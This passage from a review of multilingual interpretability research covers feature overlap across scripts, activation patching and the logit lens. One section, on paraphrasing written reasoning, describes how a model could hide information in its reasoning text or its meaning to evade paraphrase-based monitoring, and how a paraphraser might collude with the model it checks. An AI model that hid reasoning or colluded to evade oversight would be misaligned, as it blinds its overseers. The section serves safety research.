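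| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All three, and the meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

Switching a Serbian sentence between Latin and Cyrillic script, which changes every letter, altered the active features less than rewording an English sentence did. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that the features mainly track spelling. Cyrillic text takes more tokens, but the difference in token counts explained only about 3% of the variation in feature overlap between the scripts.

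At one of the middle layers, a text had about 22 active features on average. Two texts of that size share about 12 features if their overlap is 0.39, and about 5 if it is 0.13. The overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases peaked a little below the middle of the network at 0.57, or about 16 of 22 features.

The figure for a change of language is probably too high for languages in general, because Serbian and Russian are related and some of their words are identical in Cyrillic, such as "вода" (water). The comparison of English with Russian has less of this problem. Karne also repeated the analysis with a dictionary sixteen times as large, with smaller Gemma models, and with Llama 3.1 8B. The general pattern held, but the amount of overlap changed. In Llama, the overlap between the two Serbian scripts averaged 0.48 instead of 0.73. A rule such as "anything above 0.5 counts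 as invariant" would therefore give different results for different models and dictionaries.

The main weakness of these comparisons, and of those by Lindsey and colleagues, is that the baseline texts differ too much from the originals. A sentence and its translation share not only a meaning but also a topic, numerals and often names. An unrelated sentence usually differs in all of these. A much better baseline for an English sentence about a committee approving a budget would be a Russian sentence in which the committee rejects it. If the Russian sentence shared as many features with the English one as a correct translation did, those features would be tracking committees and budgets, not the committee's decision.

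### Whether a feature's label holds in another language

Overlap scores describe whole lists of features, but people who use features usually rely on a single feature's label. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, a language model writes each label after reading the texts that activate the feature most. To test these labels, Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content, such as "diseases and conditions". Karne then counted how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

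| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian translation of the original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |
| Unrelated English sentence | 78.3% | 94.5% |

For example, a feature labelled "mice" fired on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian, a gap that the label does not indicate.

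The comparison between English and Serbian somewhat favors English. Karne chose features because they had fired on the English and Russian versions, so the features were bound to do better in those languages, and Karne treats the size of the gap as an upper limit. Neither Serbian script had this advantage, so the difference between the two scripts is the most reliable result. It grew with depth, from almost nothing at layer 16 to 1.35 times as many misses in Cyrillic as in Latin at layer 53. At the deepest layers tested in two smaller Gemma models, the ratios were 1.33 and 1.18.

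The last row of the table suggests part of the reason the features miss more Serbian sentences in deeper layers. At layer 16 they fired on more than a fifth of unrelated English sentences, so their low miss rate on Serbian came partly from firing so readily. By layer 53 they were more selective. Greater selectivity can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have increased misses on English paraphrases, and those fell by half.

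Karne's explanation is that features work best on the forms a model saw most often in training. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in recent large web crawls, Russian of about 6–7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%, and Latin letters seem to be more common than Cyrillic in Serbian text online. Miss rates rise in the same order. But a ranking of four items is weak evidence, especially because the way features were selected favoured English and Russian. Cyrillic Serbian also takes more tokens than Latin Serbian, and Karne compared token counts only with the overlap scores, not with the missed labels. A stronger test would be to train several small models on different proportions of Latin and Cyrillic text and see whether the gap reverses.

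When a feature fails to fire, the model may still have recognised the content. Karne suggests that a more general feature may fire instead. For instance, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" failed to fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but a feature for sport in general may have been active. If so, the model recognised the content less precisely, and a researcher should be able to see this by listing the features that fire in Serbian but not in English, which Karne leaves for future work. Even then, someone monitoring only the original feature would still miss the sentence.

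The way Karne counts misses could also make the features look less reliable than they are. A feature in this kind of dictionary outputs zero unless its response exceeds a threshold. At one middle layer, the typical active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a response more than 40% weaker in Serbian would count as a miss. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence. The "mice" feature might have been active at the Serbian word for mice but inactive by the full stop. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, counted a feature as active if it fired anywhere in a paragraph.

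Some of the labels were wrong to begin with. Karne inspected 60 of the misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly fitted the texts that activated the feature most, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. It did not fire on the Cyrillic version, but that is hardly a failure to detect emergency preparedness. If anything, the English response doesn't fit the label. The miss rates therefore include both features that lose a concept in Serbian and labels that never described the feature well. Both are a problem for anyone relying on the labels, but only the first is a failure of invariance.

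### Language detectors and romanised text

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to contradict Karne. They converted sentences in Hindi, Russian, Japanese and other languages into Latin letters, which changes the script but keeps the words. They compared which of the models' neurons and features were associated with each language before and after. The overlap was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. Even Hindi in Latin letters activated largely separate sets with and without accents. Averaged over languages, the overlap between native and romanised text was about 0.11 in a Llama model with one billion parameters and about 0.25 in one with eight billion.

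Karne's objection, mentioned earlier, is that romanised text is rare and unnatural. Verma and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by asking the models to translate romanised sentences into English. On a score that compares a translation with a reference, the larger Llama model reached 0.67 for romanised Russian and 0.75 for Russian in Cyrillic, so it could evidently handle romanised Russian fairly well. But for Japanese it scored only 0.14 on romanised text, against 0.67 on the usual script, and the results for Korean and Urdu were similar. The model may have been barely able to interpret romanised text in those languages, in which case a low overlap would be expected.

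The two studies also looked at different features, which probably matters more. Verma and colleagues estimated how often each unit fires in each language and selected the units that fire mostly in one. This excludes any feature that responds equally to mentions of dogs in Hindi, Russian and English. The remaining units detect a particular language, and the study found that they depend heavily on the script. Karne counted every feature active at the end of a sentence, whatever it responded to.

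Another experiment by Verma and colleagues supports this reading. When they shuffled the words within each sentence, the overlap was about 0.60, much higher than after romanisation. Romanisation preserves meaning, whereas shuffling can turn "The dog bit the postman" into "The postman bit the dog". If the units represented content, we would expect more overlap after romanisation than after shuffling.

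So the studies are compatible, because a model can have content features that stay the same when the script changes alongside language features that do not. Applying the selection procedure of Verma and colleagues to Serbian would test whether the choice of features explains the disagreement. It would if the language detectors for Latin and Cyrillic Serbian also turned out to be largely separate. If they were mostly the same, Karne would be right that the romanised text was the problem.

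### Shared features for grammar, style and layout

Features shared across languages can also represent grammar rather than what a particular text says. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features of grammatical concepts, such as plural number and past tense, in 23 languages. They used Llama 3 8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which its developers designed for those 23 languages. They trained a probe for each concept in each language, then found the 32 features that most influenced its predictions.

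For some concepts, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. The features also distinguished between concepts fairly well, since two different concepts shared about 14% of their multilingual features on average. The overlap was higher for concepts that grammar combines in one word. For example, masculine gender and singular number, which the French pronoun "il" expresses together, shared about 41%.

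A memorised list of translations does not easily explain the result for gender. "Table" is feminine in French ("la table") but masculine in German ("der Tisch"), so a list that paired them would group words of different genders. A gender feature that works in both languages has to follow something other than translation. One reason for caution about the amount of sharing is that Brinkmann and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders mostly on English text, which may have left the autoencoders with few features for things that English lacks. They did check that the autoencoders could reconstruct activations from other languages.

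They also tested whether the probes needed the shared features. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the Llama probes' accuracy to 61%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. The probes therefore depended mostly on a small group of widely shared features. The researchers also note that some features with a large effect on a probe had less effect on what the model wrote.

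Features for style can also be shared across languages. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) identifies a set of features for informal language that recur across languages, and finds that their directions are more similar to one another than to those of randomly chosen features. Layout features can be shared too. Besides the punctuation detectors described earlier, *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* lists a feature that fires on the word introducing an answer, whether this is English "is", German "ist" or Spanish "es". This feature is invariant but contains no information about what the answer is.

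Karne's data give a rough estimate of how much of the overlap comes from features like these. At layer 16, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared an average of about 16 features, but fewer than 4 had labels purely about content. At layer 53 they shared about 10, of which about 5 had such labels. Most of the others had labels about formatting, script or particular tokens, and some had labels that mixed form with content. Labels are unreliable, so these numbers could be well off, but they suggest that half or more of the shared features may have little to do with what the sentence is about, even when script, wording and language all change.

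### Degree and range

Invariance in these studies is partial and varies by language and script. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share many more features than unrelated sentences do, but far from all of them, so the result supports neither a complete separation of languages nor a single representation of meaning common to them all. A feature can also be reliable in English, less reliable in Russian, and miss a third of cases in Cyrillic Serbian, and an average across the three would hide these differences.

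A researcher who finds that the dog unit responds to "dog", "chien" and "собака" should therefore report which forms she tested, at which layer, and how strongly the unit responds to unrelated words. Karne proposes that the systems that write labels use examples from several languages and flag any feature that responds inconsistently to equivalent texts. This would have flagged the "mice" feature if the examples had included Serbian in Cyrillic script.

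## Whether the model uses the shared representation

A feature can be active in two languages without affecting what the model writes in either, because overlap is only a correlation between activations and texts. To find out whether later layers use a shared feature, a researcher has to change it and see what happens to the output.

Deleting the feature can show whether the model needs it. Replacing it is often more informative, because the researcher can predict a particular new answer. If she copies the activations for the English word "cat" into a Russian prompt about a dog, and the model then writes that the animal meows, she has good evidence that later layers use those activations to determine which animal is meant. Random damage to the network would hardly ever produce that answer. The swaps in the "opposite of small" task were replacements of this kind, but they covered only one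 kind of sentence in one model.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied activation patching to the translation of single words. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each prompt contains five example translations from one language to another, followed by a new word to translate. In their illustration, the model has to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in one prompt and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in another. The researchers copied the activations at the final token of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time, and found that the model's answer depended on the layer.

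| Layer of the copy | Answer to the "lemon" prompt | What the copy changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | The language |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian | The language and the concept |

This pattern, averaged over 200 prompt pairs, suggests that the model determines the output language by about layer 12 and the concept a few layers later. Between those points, a researcher can change the language without changing the concept.

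To change the concept but not the language, Dumas and colleagues copied the activations at the word to be translated, instead of those at the final token, at a chosen layer and every later one. The model then answered with the Chinese word for "book" if the copying began at layer 15 or earlier. After that layer, the final token's activations already contained the information needed from the word.

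These results still fit two accounts. The model may represent books in a way that doesn't depend on language. Or it may have a separate code for "book" in each language, along with a procedure for translating each code into Chinese. The researchers separated the accounts by averaging. Suppose that the activations for a word are the sum of a part for its concept and a part for its language. Averaging the activations for "book" over several languages then gives

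average = concept part + average of the language parts,

so the concept survives. If each language had its own code, the average would be a mixture that matches none of them. Averaging several measurements of someone's height gives a better estimate of the height, but averaging the person's home and work telephone numbers gives a number that reaches nobody.

The model translated correctly from activations averaged over five languages, and it gave the right Chinese word a higher probability than it did with activations from a single language. Averaging over different prompts for the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement, so smoothing out differences between prompts does not fully explain it. The same improvement appeared in other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. It is stronger evidence for a shared representation than correct translation alone. If each language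 had its own code, the average might still contain a usable trace of each, but a trace should work worse than the full code.

The comparison is less clean because the five input languages included Chinese, which was also the language of the answer, so the model may partly have copied the Chinese word. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, where they inserted averages from prompts in eight other languages into an English prompt that asks for a definition. By a similarity score, the resulting definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote after reading the English word, or closer. However, all the words were simple, and the researchers did not test concepts that only some languages have a word for, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

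### When shared concepts form in training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging test in *When Meanings Meet*, using 26 saved copies of EuroLLM-1.7B from successive stages of training. They used 398 nouns with human translations and excluded the prompt's two languages from the average. For French to English, for example, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages, so there was no English word to copy. From early in training, the model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as it normally translated the same word for most language pairs.

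Körner and colleagues found little sign that the model first learns separate codes for each language and merges them later. If it did, activations from a purely English prompt should have worked well long before the averages did. The English activations were the best at first for English answers, but the averages were not far behind, and for Chinese and Russian answers the averages were as good or better. However, the first copy of the model they tested comes from 4,000 steps into training, and a very short stage with separate codes could have ended by then. EuroLLM's training text also includes translated sentences, so the model may have learned which words belong together from something like a dictionary. The patching shows that the model uses this connection, however it learned it.

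Native speakers then sorted the model's errors by hand. More of the errors were partly right, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "arrow" for "archer", than completely wrong. The inserted activations therefore often conveyed roughly the right meaning but not the exact concept. Patching worked less well for rare words than for common ones, and for the rarest words in French and Spanish it produced more errors than ordinary translation.

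Some of the apparent improvements only changed which meaning of an ambiguous French word the model translated. The French "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". Without patching, the model answered "avocado", which was scored as wrong, and with patching it answered "attorney". Similarly, it copied the French "tour" unchanged without patching and answered "tower" with it. Averaging over many languages removes ambiguity specific to French. We would expect this if the languages share a concept, so it doesn't undermine the case for one. But part of the gain from averaging may come from choosing the expected sense of a word rather than from representing that sense more accurately.

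### Heads that track a relation and heads that produce the answer

The concepts patched so far were things, such as books and skirts. A model must also represent relations, such as being the opposite of something, and it is much less clear that the model uses its most invariant representation for these.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plurals. Each prompt gave a few examples of one relation and ended with a new word. The prompts came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each relation had 50 prompts in each format, for a total of 1,050. The researchers tested four models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

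The researchers examined *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and ranked them in two ways. To rank the heads by causal effect, they replaced the first word of each example pair in a prompt with an unrelated word. "Hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?" became "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", which gives the model no reason to answer "dirty". They then set one head's activations to their average over intact prompts and measured how much the probability of "dirty" rose.

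The similarity ranking is based on comparing each head's outputs for every pair of prompts, without using the model's answers. It measures whether the outputs are more alike for prompts with the same relation than for other pairs, whatever the prompts' formats. A head ranks high if its output for an English question about opposites is close to its output for a multiple-choice question about opposites, and far from its output for an English question about plurals. This ranking therefore rewards discrimination between relations as well as invariance to format.

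In all four models, the five heads ranked most invariant included none of the five ranked highest for producing the answer. This is strong evidence that the most invariant heads are not also the ones that produce the answer. It is weaker evidence that the two groups are completely separate, because even two unrelated rankings would rarely share any of their top five. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, 28 heads were in the top 100 on both rankings, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

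A *function vector* is the sum of the outputs of the top causal heads, and a *concept vector* is the sum of the outputs of the top similarity heads. For the same relation, function vectors from open and multiple-choice questions had a cosine similarity near zero. The function vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word, so the difference was not just due to multiple-choice answers being letters. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though they still contained some information about the format.

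The researchers had chosen the concept heads for being invariant across these formats, so the similarity scores alone could not confirm the invariance, and they tested the vectors by steering. One of their prompts mixes English opposites with translations from English into French and ends with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gives a probability of 49% to the first token of the French "salé" and only 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added a vector for opposites.

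| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su" and "dou", up 31 and 27 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

"Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards an opposite in French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts pushed it to open a bracket, as if to write "(a)". The concept vector pushed it towards "sweet" every time. Opiełka and colleagues describe this as the difference between equivariance and invariance.

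The researchers also tested whether the concept vector stood only for "opposite in English". They took the vector from English prompts and applied it to Spanish ones. It pushed the model towards Spanish opposites, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). So the vector appears to strengthen the "opposite" relation while the rest of the prompt determines the language.

### Whether the model needs the invariant heads

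Steering shows that later layers can respond to the concept vector, but not that they depend on it without intervention. The researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, so the model was responding to stronger vectors than it would normally encounter. Even so, the concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the vector and the test used the same format. The concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests but not to introduce one.

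Copying activations between prompts of the same format might bias the causal ranking towards heads tied to that format. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues copied activations between formats in Llama 3.1 70B. In all six combinations, the top five heads included between one and four of the original function heads and none of the concept heads. The evidence comes mainly from four of these combinations, because the two that copied activations from open questions into multiple-choice ones had little effect. In those two, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.01 or 0.02, compared with 0.41 from French to English.

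The result also shows that low similarity does not prove that two vectors have separate functions. Function vectors from multiple-choice and open questions have very low cosine similarity, yet activations copied from multiple-choice prompts helped restore the right answer to open ones. Later layers may use a small component that the two kinds of vector share, which has little effect on their cosine similarity.

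Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for the concept heads. These heads may detect the relation and pass it on to the function heads, which carry it out, or they may be a backup that matters only when the usual mechanism fails. Deleting heads could help decide between these explanations. Deleting the concept heads should harm the model's answers straight away if they pass the relation on, but should matter mainly when the function heads are also deleted if they are a backup. The researchers also used the similarity ranking to find heads that track all seven relations at once, so they could have missed a head that represents only opposites and that the model uses. On the present evidence, the model represents these relations invariantly but mostly uses format-dependent mechanisms to answer.

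### Swapping features during mathematical reasoning

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang asked whether features that two languages share are interchangeable. Five small models solved school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers kept only the problems that a model had solved in all six languages. They then found, for example, the features that were active in both the German and Russian solutions, and replaced their values in the German activations with the Russian values. If the features have the same function in both languages, the model's next-token probabilities should barely change.

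The experiment used two kinds of sparse autoencoder. The ordinary kind is trained only to reconstruct the activations. The other kind's training also rewards invariance, favouring similar features for solutions to the same problem in any language and different features for different problems. Both are applied to the same model. The table shows how the reward affected CKA, a measure of how well two patterns of similarity agree, and the disruption that a swap caused per shared feature.

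| Model | Features shared between languages, ordinary training | Average rise in CKA with the reward | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

The reward was meant to make the languages' representations more similar, and by CKA it did so in every model. But in Llama, where CKA rose most, the features became more interchangeable at fewer than half the layers, and in Gemma they became less interchangeable at every layer. Both models would have appeared to improve if judged by CKA alone.

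Gemma also shows why we need to test whether shared features distinguish one problem from another. Different languages shared about 90% of their active features, but these features were much the same whatever the problem. In a check on the ordinary autoencoder, swapping in values from a different problem was no more disruptive than swapping in values from the same problem in another language.

Dividing the disruption by the number of shared features makes the Qwen results look somewhat better than they are, because the reward also increased that number. At one layer of the smaller Qwen model, the disruption per feature fell, yet swaps changed the most likely next token in 30% of cases instead of 26%. By this simpler measure, the reward helped at 21 of the 25 Qwen layers, which is still a clear improvement. Bogdanov and Huang took this measurement at the end of the reasoning, where the model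 turns to its answer, so it may provide little evidence about the arithmetic before that point.

### Paraphrasing a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and later computation can use this text as an intermediate representation. The text is much easier to change than activations. Suppose a model computes 17 × 6 by writing "10 times 6 is 60, 7 times 6 is 42, so the total is 102". A researcher can replace this with "six tens make 60 and six sevens make 42, which comes to 102" and let the model continue. If the model's answers stay the same over many such changes, they did not depend on the exact wording.

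The answer could also stay the same after a paraphrase because the model was not using its written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes cases where a misleading hint changes a model's answer while its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. That paper counts written reasoning as necessary only if disturbing it changes the answer. A paraphrase test therefore needs a control in which the researcher removes the reasoning or changes its content.

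Anthropic included such a control in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, to check whether the model was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning. The company retrained a model on the original reasoning, on paraphrases of it, or on empty reasoning. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the card, the first two versions solved about 86% of mathematics problems at the first attempt, and the third only 16%. The content of the reasoning evidently mattered far more than its original wording. The test shows what a model can learn from paraphrased reasoning, but not whether Mythos would continue correctly if someone reworded its reasoning halfway through.

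von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested that more directly. They interrupted nine open models at five points in their reasoning on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. Another model paraphrased everything written so far, and the original model then carried on. The models mostly still reached the right answer, especially the larger ones, but paraphrasing shortened their reasoning and made them less accurate. It also removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". Irrelevant text and deliberate mistakes, by contrast, often prompted the models to express doubt and recover.

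von Recum and colleagues conclude that the models are not invariant to style. Another reading is that the paraphrases changed the meaning. "Let me check" expresses uncertainty about the previous step, so deleting it is much like turning "may" into "will". A paraphraser with instructions to keep every doubt but reword it, for example by writing "hold on" for "wait", would help to decide between the two. The models' ability to recover also complicates the control. If someone changes 42 to 45 in the multiplication and the model still answers 102, it may have ignored the step or corrected it, and the researcher has to read what follows to find out.

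Paraphrase invariance could serve as a safety requirement for people who want to rely on written reasoning to supervise AI. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses this idea and proposes a measure of how much consecutive computation a model can do without passing through human-readable text. A stricter standard would also require the model to behave the same when a paraphraser rewrites its reasoning after every step or every few steps. The paraphraser could also scramble anything people cannot interpret, for instance by replacing an unexplained 20-digit number with a random one.

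Sheffield and colleagues think companies should measure this, but they leave it out of their main definition, mainly because it may not hold in a strong form even for current models, and because it is hard to predict whether it will hold for future models, since nobody can check before training them. Paraphrasing only occasionally would not be enough, because a model could reason in a hidden code between paraphrases and then write the conclusion in plain words, which would survive the next paraphrase. Choosing a paraphraser is also difficult, because a weak model might miss hidden content and a strong one might cooperate with the model it is supposed to check.

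In principle, a model could also put its hidden code into the meaning of the text. It might use "good" to mean "bad" throughout, and the paraphraser would preserve every "good". Sheffield and colleagues think a model is unlikely to develop a sophisticated code of this kind by itself, but they point out that developers could deliberately train a model to use one, with a small network that turns arbitrary data into sentences whose meaning survives rewording. Such a system would pass the paraphrase test even though the meaning a reader takes from its sentences would be unrelated to what it was computing.

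## Whether the shared representation is English

Patching experiments show that models use some representation that several languages share, but that representation might be English. Most models learn mainly from English text, so a model could convert "chien" and "собака" into "dog" early on and use the English word from then on. Under this *English-medium hypothesis*, the dog unit passes a translation test because it detects one English word, so passing the test is not evidence of a concept beyond that word.

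The hypothesis that the model internally translates other languages into English is harder to rule out than the hypothesis that it stores a list of translations. The Russian word "собака" means "dog" but is also the name of the @ sign, so a good translator renders it as "at" in an email address. The dog unit's activation would therefore stay low there even if the unit only detected the English word "dog". Patching with activations averaged over several languages would also work, because each language would contribute the same English word. However, the hypothesis does not explain invariance to paraphrase within English. It also does not explain how the model chooses correctly between "dog" and "at", which requires already having determined which one the Russian text means.

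| Test | Prediction if the model translates into English | Prediction if languages share concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Read the middle layers of a model trained mostly on English | English words | Possibly English words, if concepts lie near them |
| Train a model without English | No shared representation, unless another language takes over | A shared representation |
| Compare separate models that each know one language | No particular resemblance | Some resemblance, if the languages describe similar things |
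| Compare foreign words for a baseball bat and the animal | Similar activations, because English has one word for both | Different activations |

### Reading a provisional next word

Much of the evidence comes from the *logit lens*, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model chooses its next token by comparing its final activations, *h*, with a stored vector *u* for each token *t* in its vocabulary:

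P(t) ∝ exp(u_t · h).

The activation vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can apply this formula to an earlier layer and see which word the model would write if it skipped the remaining layers. For example, if "flower" scores 9 and the Chinese "花" scores 6, the lens gives the English word about 20 times the probability of the Chinese one, since e³ ≈ 20.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate by applying the lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French "fleur" (flower). In the largest model, with 80 layers, the lens showed nothing sensible for the first 40. It mostly showed the English translation from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word replaced it only in the last ten.

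Wendler and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 works in concepts that are biased towards English, so English is a pivot in a semantic sense and not a purely lexical one. They do not conclude that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese, because the lens detects only the part of the activations that bears on the next word. By their measure, the activations were about 20% as close to the vectors for output words as a typical output word is, and this rose to 30% only when the answer switched to Chinese. An English word can therefore be the nearest word to the activations without being close to them. The rest of the activations could hold information about the context or the target language.

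The vocabulary may also exaggerate the role of English, because the lens can show only words or fragments that exist as tokens. When the task was only to repeat a word, Chinese rose alongside English, but in the other languages tested, English rose first. All of the chosen Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

### The strongest evidence for English

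*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) defends the English-centred view with evidence from whole sentences. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced the French words. The amount of English varied by model. In Mandarin, 71% of the words that Gemma 2 wrote had an English equivalent in the earlier layers, compared with 41% for Aya 23, the most multilingual of the four models tested.

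Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals, using vectors made from sentences in different languages. English vectors generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that vectors from all languages should work about equally well if the representation is universal.

That inference is premature, because a model that processes Dutch less well than English will produce a noisier vector from Dutch sentences even if the concept belongs to no language. The researchers could check this by averaging over more Dutch sentences to reduce the noise and seeing whether the gap closes. Llama and Aya also produced articles and other grammatical words mostly without going through English, so they were not composing an English sentence and translating it. The results do show that the shared representation favours English,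 which Wendler and colleagues also accept. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a representation that lies nearest to English words should count as English.

### The semantic hub

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model places inputs with similar meanings near one another, whatever their language or medium. It also proposes that this shared region lies near the words of the model's dominant language, but the first claim could be true without the second. The hypothesis is named after a theory that one region of the brain integrates what people learn through different senses.

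The language closest to a model's shared representation depends on its training text, and English has no special status. Llama 3's middle layers were closer to English words when the model was given Chinese text, while those of Baichuan 2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, were closer to Chinese words when it was given English text. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, where the lens mostly showed meaningless symbols. BLOOM's activations for a sentence and its translation were still more similar than those for unrelated sentences.

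BLOOM provides limited evidence for language-neutral concepts because it does poorly on harder comparisons. In one, Wu and colleagues compared sentences like "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical formula for the same meaning, and with the same formula with the two names swapped. The Llama models' activations were closer for the correct formula, so these models distinguished who sold the cake to whom. BLOOM did little better than chance, so much of its similarity between translations may come from their shared topics.

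Llama 3's activations were also similar for arithmetic expressions with the same value. The activations for "5+3" were closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for sums with other values, although the two expressions share no words or numbers. The researchers also steered Llama 3's Spanish and Chinese writing to be more positive or negative. Vectors made from the English words "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as vectors made from their Spanish or Chinese equivalents, whereas Schut and colleagues found that English vectors worked better. The two studies used different models, topics and measures of success, so the advantage of English vectors may not be general.

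### Hindi words in Latin letters

Besides English, the middle layers sometimes contain a romanized form of the output word. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens while Llama 2 translated the French "porte" (door) into Hindi. Before the model wrote the Hindi word in its own script, the lens showed pieces of "darwaza", the same word in Latin letters. They call this *latent romanization* and found it in six of the seven languages they measured, including Tamil and Georgian. Chinese was the exception.

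Romanized spelling, which Saji and colleagues see as a bridge between a shared concept and the native script, is at most an occasional one. In Gemma 2, romanized pieces reached a probability of 0.1 in at most about 1% of cases at a word's first token, rising to as much as 20% at its last. By the last token the model has mostly chosen the word, so the romanized pieces are probably better evidence of how it spells than of what it represents. Still, a researcher using the lens could easily mistake Latin letters in the middle layers for English.

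Their patching results bear more directly on concepts. They copied activations from a word, written in either its native script or Latin letters, into a prompt for an Italian translation. The probability of the copied concept was nearly identical with either script. Verma and colleagues found low overlap after romanization, but they looked only at language detectors, so the two results do not conflict.

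### Models trained without English

Some evidence for a shared representation does not show whether that representation is conceptual or English. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's ability in each of two languages largely predicts how well it translates between them, with no adjustment for the particular pair. This is good evidence against a separate route for every pair of languages. But a model that always translated through English would show the same pattern, since its French-to-Chinese translations would depend on how well it translates French into English and English into Chinese.

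Removing English from the training text is a more direct test. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and compared it with models whose training text was between 20% and 90% English. A cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, finds features and follows their effects across layers.

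For each feature, they calculated the share *p* of its activity in each language and then the entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

scaled to run from 0 to 1. With five languages, a feature that fires in only one scores 0, a feature split equally between two scores about 0.43, and a feature that fires equally in all five scores 1. The average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6.

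The English-medium hypothesis cannot explain this result. French or Arabic could be the medium instead, but none of the four languages dominated the training text, so there is no obvious reason to expect the model to favour one. The result is weaker as evidence for concepts, because entropy measures only how evenly a feature fires across languages, and a feature for full stops could score 1. Harrasse and colleagues allow that models trained mostly on English may favour it, so English could be the usual medium in such models without being necessary for a shared representation.

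### Models that know only one language

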